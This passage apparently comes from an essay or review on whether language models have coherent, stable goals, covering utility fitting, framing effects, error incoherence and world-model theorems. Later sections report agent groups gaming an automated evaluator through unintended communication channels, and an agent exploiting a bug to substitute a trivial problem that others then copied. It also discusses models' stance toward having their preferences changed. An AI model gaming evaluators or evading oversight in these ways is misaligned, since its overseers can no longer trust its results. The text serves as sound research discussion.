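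Anchoring, the tendency of estimates to stay close to an initial number, is an example. Suppose somebody's first guess is 20 units too high and each adjustment halves the remaining error. Each adjustment adds a penalty of 1 point for time and effort, and each unit of error left at the end also adds 1 point. After $n$ adjustments the total penalty is $20/2^n + n$, which is lowest at $n = 4$, with an error of 1.25 left. If each adjustment adds 4 points instead, the best stopping point is $n = 2$, which leaves an error of 5. The analysis predicts more anchoring under time pressure and less when errors carry larger penalties, and experiments by Lieder, Griffiths and colleagues found both effects.

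A modeller who is free to invent the costs can make any habit optimal, just as any habit maximises some reward. This problem doesn't arise when researchers measure the costs in one task and use them to predict behaviour in another. Even then, a successful prediction shows only that the person uses their mind well in that task, and their choices are no closer to those of an unlimited agent.

### What language models choose

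Language models allow a more direct test, because researchers can compare weaker and stronger versions of similar systems. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave 23 models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. Each model had to answer "A" or "B" to show which outcome it preferred. They then looked for a utility function that fitted the answers. Their method gives each outcome an average utility $m$ and a variance $v$. To estimate how likely the model is to prefer outcome $x$ to outcome $y$, it first calculates a standardised difference,

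$$d=\frac{m_x-m_y}{\sqrt{v_x+v_y}},$$

and then uses the bell curve to turn $d$ into a probability. If the averages differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose $x$ about 84% of the time.

| Property | How it changed in more capable models |
|---|---|
| Circular preferences among three outcomes | Fell below 1% in the largest |
| Gap between a lottery's utility and the average utility of its prizes | Shrank |
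| Free-form answers that named the option with the highest utility | Rose above 60% in the largest |
| Discounting of delayed money | Came closer to a hyperbolic curve |
| Utility of gaining power by coercion | Fell |
| Utility of having one's own strong preferences reversed | Fell |

The low rate of circular preferences is good evidence that the answers follow a consistent order. A model that picked at random from each pair would produce a cycle in a quarter of all triples. The results for lotteries also suggest that larger models come closer to maximising expected utility.

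In choices about delayed money, by contrast, the larger models came closer to people and further from an ideal agent with stable plans. Mazeika and colleagues offered models a choice between \$1,000 now and some other amount after 1 to 60 months. GPT-4o's answers closely followed a hyperbolic curve, as people's choices also tend to, and the hyperbolic fit improved with size across the models that gave consistent answers. An agent that applies such a curve afresh each day reverses its own plans.

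The last two rows of the table bear on instrumental convergence. The theory predicts a growing resistance to changed preferences, though Mazeika and colleagues add that their results do not show models actively resisting such changes. The theory does not obviously predict a growing aversion to coercive power. Both trends could result from training on human writing and human feedback rather than from a general tendency of capable agents.

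The method also smooths out some inconsistency. Mazeika and colleagues showed each pair of outcomes in both orders and combined the answers. A model that always answered "A" would have chosen each outcome half the time, so the analysis would treat it as indifferent between them. Researchers could classify this preference for the first option as indifference or incoherence, depending on what they want to know.

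### Whether the preferences are stable

A single utility function still fits newer models well. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (June 2026) tested seven models, including GPT-5.4-mini, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2.5, on outcomes concerning religions, animals, countries and policies. The fitted rankings correctly predicted an average of 94.4% of choices not used in the fitting, and the lowest figure for any model and topic was 88.9%. The paper then used the rankings in experiments on behaviour, and its subtitle refers to a "utility-behavior gap". A model can therefore have an orderly ranking of outcomes without that ranking acting as an incentive in other tasks.

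Wording can also reverse a model's choice. *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (March 2026) collected 3,280 responses from several model families to two logically equivalent descriptions of a decision. The models chose option B in 4.3% of responses to one description and 68.8% of responses to the other, whereas a rational agent should make the same choice under both. The study used only one pair of descriptions, so the size of the effect may not be typical.

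The high accuracy and the large framing effect are compatible. Mazeika's questions always use the same template, so they test whether a model's answers are consistent with each other under one description, but not whether the same ranking would appear under another. Similarly, a person might answer a questionnaire consistently, then give quite different but equally consistent answers when somebody rewrites it. To infer that person's goals, we would need a reason to trust one version over the other.

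In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Tom Everitt and colleagues (2025) asked instead whether models use the abilities they have. They gave models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic tasks that required gathering information, making a mental effort and carrying out a plan. They used smaller subtasks to estimate each model's abilities, then compared its performance on the whole task with what those abilities should have made possible. For example, a model that could measure an object accurately by repeating a noisy measurement, but stops after one attempt, isn't fully using its ability for the goal. Most of the models fell short in this way, and prompting them to try harder made only a moderate difference.

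Better performance in these tests therefore did not necessarily mean greater goal-directedness. A more capable model may get better results because it has more ability, even if it uses no larger a share of it than a weaker model does.

### Consistent and inconsistent errors

Looking at how a system fails is another way to find out whether it has a stable aim. A system that pursues the wrong goal competently should fail in the same way every time, while one without a stable aim should fail differently on each attempt. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured this by splitting a model's average error into two parts,

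$$\text{error}=\text{bias}^2+\text{variance}.$$

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one. Variance measures how much its answers differ between attempts. "Error-incoherence" is variance divided by total error.

Suppose the correct answer is 10. A model that answers 7 every time has a squared bias of 9 and no variance, so its error-incoherence is 0. A model that answers 8 half the time and 14 the other half averages 11. Its squared bias is 1 and its variance is 9, so its error-incoherence is 0.9.

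Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, programming problems and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. Errors were more incoherent on tasks where the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. This is partly because harder tasks take longer. But among attempts at the same question, the longer ones were still much more incoherent than the shorter ones, though about equally accurate.

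Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent on easy questions and less coherent on the hardest ones, though the latter trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained networks of different sizes to imitate an optimiser, a program that searches step by step for the lowest value of a mathematical function. Bias fell much faster than variance as the networks grew, meaning that they learned to aim for the lowest value sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

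Hägele and colleagues infer that the failures of advanced AI will often resemble industrial accidents more than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. They give two possible reasons. Only a tiny share of all possible dynamical systems optimise a fixed goal, so building one that does should take considerable effort. Small errors also accumulate over a long series of actions unless something corrects them.

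The measurements are careful, but "more incoherent" is easy to misread. Suppose a small model has a squared bias of 60 and a variance of 40, and a large one has a squared bias of 2 and a variance of 8. The large model's error-incoherence is 0.8, up from 0.4, yet its bias and variance are both much lower, so it is closer to the optimum. A rise in this ratio means that variance makes up more of the remaining error, which doesn't refute the claim that capable systems approach optimal behaviour.

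The argument about dynamical systems is weaker because engineers don't pick systems at random from all possible ones. Programs that add numbers correctly are also a tiny minority of all programs, yet calculators are common because people select for them. Training likewise selects for success at tasks, and an approximate optimiser may be enough.

Error correction can also remove much of the variance. When Hägele and colleagues averaged the answers from several o4-mini attempts at the same question, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of attempts, while bias stayed the same. They point out that an agent acting in the world often can't repeat an action and average the results. It can, however, check a plan before carrying it out.

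They mention another limit, which is that their tasks had clear right answers and, they believe, training goals that matched the intended ones fairly well. They expect that if developers reward the wrong thing, the resulting bias will become the main source of error as models improve, because the other sources shrink. The results come from models released in 2025 and may not apply to later systems.

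### Competent agents must model their world

The evidence so far concerns particular systems, but Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that the policy of any agent competent at a wide enough range of goals must contain an accurate model of its environment. This model gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and the agent's action.

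They assume that the environment has finitely many states, that the agent can see the current state and reach any state from any other, and that the transition probabilities never change. Each goal is either a sequence, such as "reach the kitchen, then the garden", or a choice between two such sequences. For every goal whose longest sequence has at most $n$ steps, the agent's chance of success must be at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance.

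In the proof, an observer recovers the model by giving the agent either-or goals and watching which part it pursues. Suppose a door opens with probability 0.7 when pushed, and the observer doesn't know this number. The observer gives the agent a goal it can meet in either of two ways, by having the door open at most 6 times in 10 pushes or more than 6 times. Each way requires a different first action, so the agent's first move shows which it has chosen. A competent agent chooses "more than 6", which has a probability of about 0.65. When the observer changes the dividing line to 7, the agent chooses "at most 7", which has a probability of about 0.62. The observer can infer from this switch that the door opens roughly two times in three. Longer series of pushes give a more precise estimate.

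Richens and colleagues prove that if $P$ is a true probability and $\hat P$ the recovered one, then

$$|\hat P-P|\le\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}} .$$

| Longest sequence $n$ | Agent's success, compared with the best possible | True probability | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | At least 90% | 0.5 | 0.106 |
| 5,000 | At least 90% | 0.5 | 0.011 |
| 5,000 | At least 10% | 0.5 | 0.032 |
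| 50 | At least 90% | 0.01 | 0.021 |

An agent that usually fails must still have an accurate model if it does reasonably well, for its level, at very long sequences. The last row shows that the agent can know little about rare events, since its error can be twice the event's probability.

Agents that care only about the immediate result are an exception. Richens and colleagues prove that the policy of such an agent can be optimal without revealing anything about the probabilities. The agent needs to know only which action is more likely to open the door right now, not how likely either is to do so.

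They also tested the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. None of the agents met the theorem's conditions, because each failed completely at some goals. The recovered model was still accurate on average, and its error shrank as the goals got longer, at about the rate in the formula. A later paper, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026), appears from its title to extend the result to agents that can't see the whole state.

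### What the theorem leaves open

The result doesn't depend on the axioms of expected utility or on how the agent works, so it would hold for an octopus or an alien as much as for a computer program. Two such agents in the same environment must encode roughly the same probabilities. This is one of the few cases where competence alone forces different reasoners to agree. They agree only about facts, though, and only after someone has specified what counts as a state and an action.

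Richens and colleagues are clear that the agent need not use the model to make decisions. A huge table listing the right action for every goal and history would also satisfy the theorem. One could extract the probabilities from it, even though it does no planning. To find out whether an agent uses its model, researchers would have to examine the agent's internals, or change them and observe the effect.

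The theorem also doesn't show what an agent wants. The goals are part of the input, and the method works only because the observer knows which goal the agent has received. The theorem's ideal agent would pursue any goal on the list, so it is a general-purpose tool, unlike the agent in the argument about shutdown, which has a goal of its own.

Planning works out a policy from a goal and a model of the world, and inferring a goal requires the policy and the model. Richens and colleagues address the remaining case, recovering the model from the goal and the policy. An observer could then use the recovered model to study what the agent does when nobody gives it a goal. However, the agent's behaviour, like the dieter's, would still fit several combinations of desires and errors.

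### Should we expect strong coherence?

A system is strongly coherent if one stable set of goals guides it across tasks, descriptions and time. Some researchers expect this of advanced AI, partly because incoherent preferences can waste resources and, in some settings, let others exploit the system. Human feedback is slow and expensive, so Genewein and colleagues expect developers to give AI more autonomy, which makes it rely more on its own objectives. They accept that a very capable system could in principle just answer questions. But even a system that only minimises its future prediction errors has an incentive to make people ask more predictable questions.

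Sceptics reply that these pressures act only on particular failures. A company will fix an agent that abandons a long programming job halfway through, but it has much less reason to care whether the agent ranks unrelated things, such as parrots and property rights, consistently. Thornley also argued that an agent can avoid exploitation without filling every gap in its preferences. On this view, training produces systems that pursue each task coherently without having a single goal behind them all.

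Recent incidents provide evidence both for and against the view that capable systems behave like rational agents. Genewein and colleagues describe groups of AI agents that had a goal, an automated evaluator and a lot of computing power. When ordinary methods failed, the agents coordinated and looked for other ways to satisfy the evaluator, sometimes through communication channels they weren't meant to have. They persistently pursued an unintended aim, which is hard to describe as random error. But the evaluator was part of the task, so the incidents don't show that the agents would have the same aim outside it.

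They also recount a 2026 study by Paglieri and colleagues, who had a group of agents prove mathematical conjectures for a simulated conference. One agent found a bug that let it replace a hard problem with a trivial one, and others copied the trick. Several more pointed out the cheating, tried to alert the organisers and finally staged a boycott. If pressure to succeed led every capable agent to the same behaviour, we would not expect such a split. But each group may have been coherent, and we can't tell from the study how either would have behaved in a different setting.

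Better evidence would come from measuring a system's goals in one setting and using them to predict its actions in another. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) takes a step in this direction by comparing the preferences that language models state with those that their choices reveal, including choices between medical programmes described in different words. The sceptics' position would be hard to defend if a ranking of a system's preferences, measured in advance, predicted what it did unprompted in long tasks, including actions that hindered its assigned work, and if these predictions improved as systems became more capable. The evidence would be especially strong if the system reached the same unintended result by different routes on repeated attempts.

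It would count heavily against the expectation of strong coherence if systems became much more capable while their priorities kept changing with the wording or the task. The inconsistencies would have to leave the systems worse off, since nobody claims that training removes harmless ones. Researchers on both sides would also need to name the candidate goal before the test, because someone who chooses it afterwards can find a goal to fit any result.
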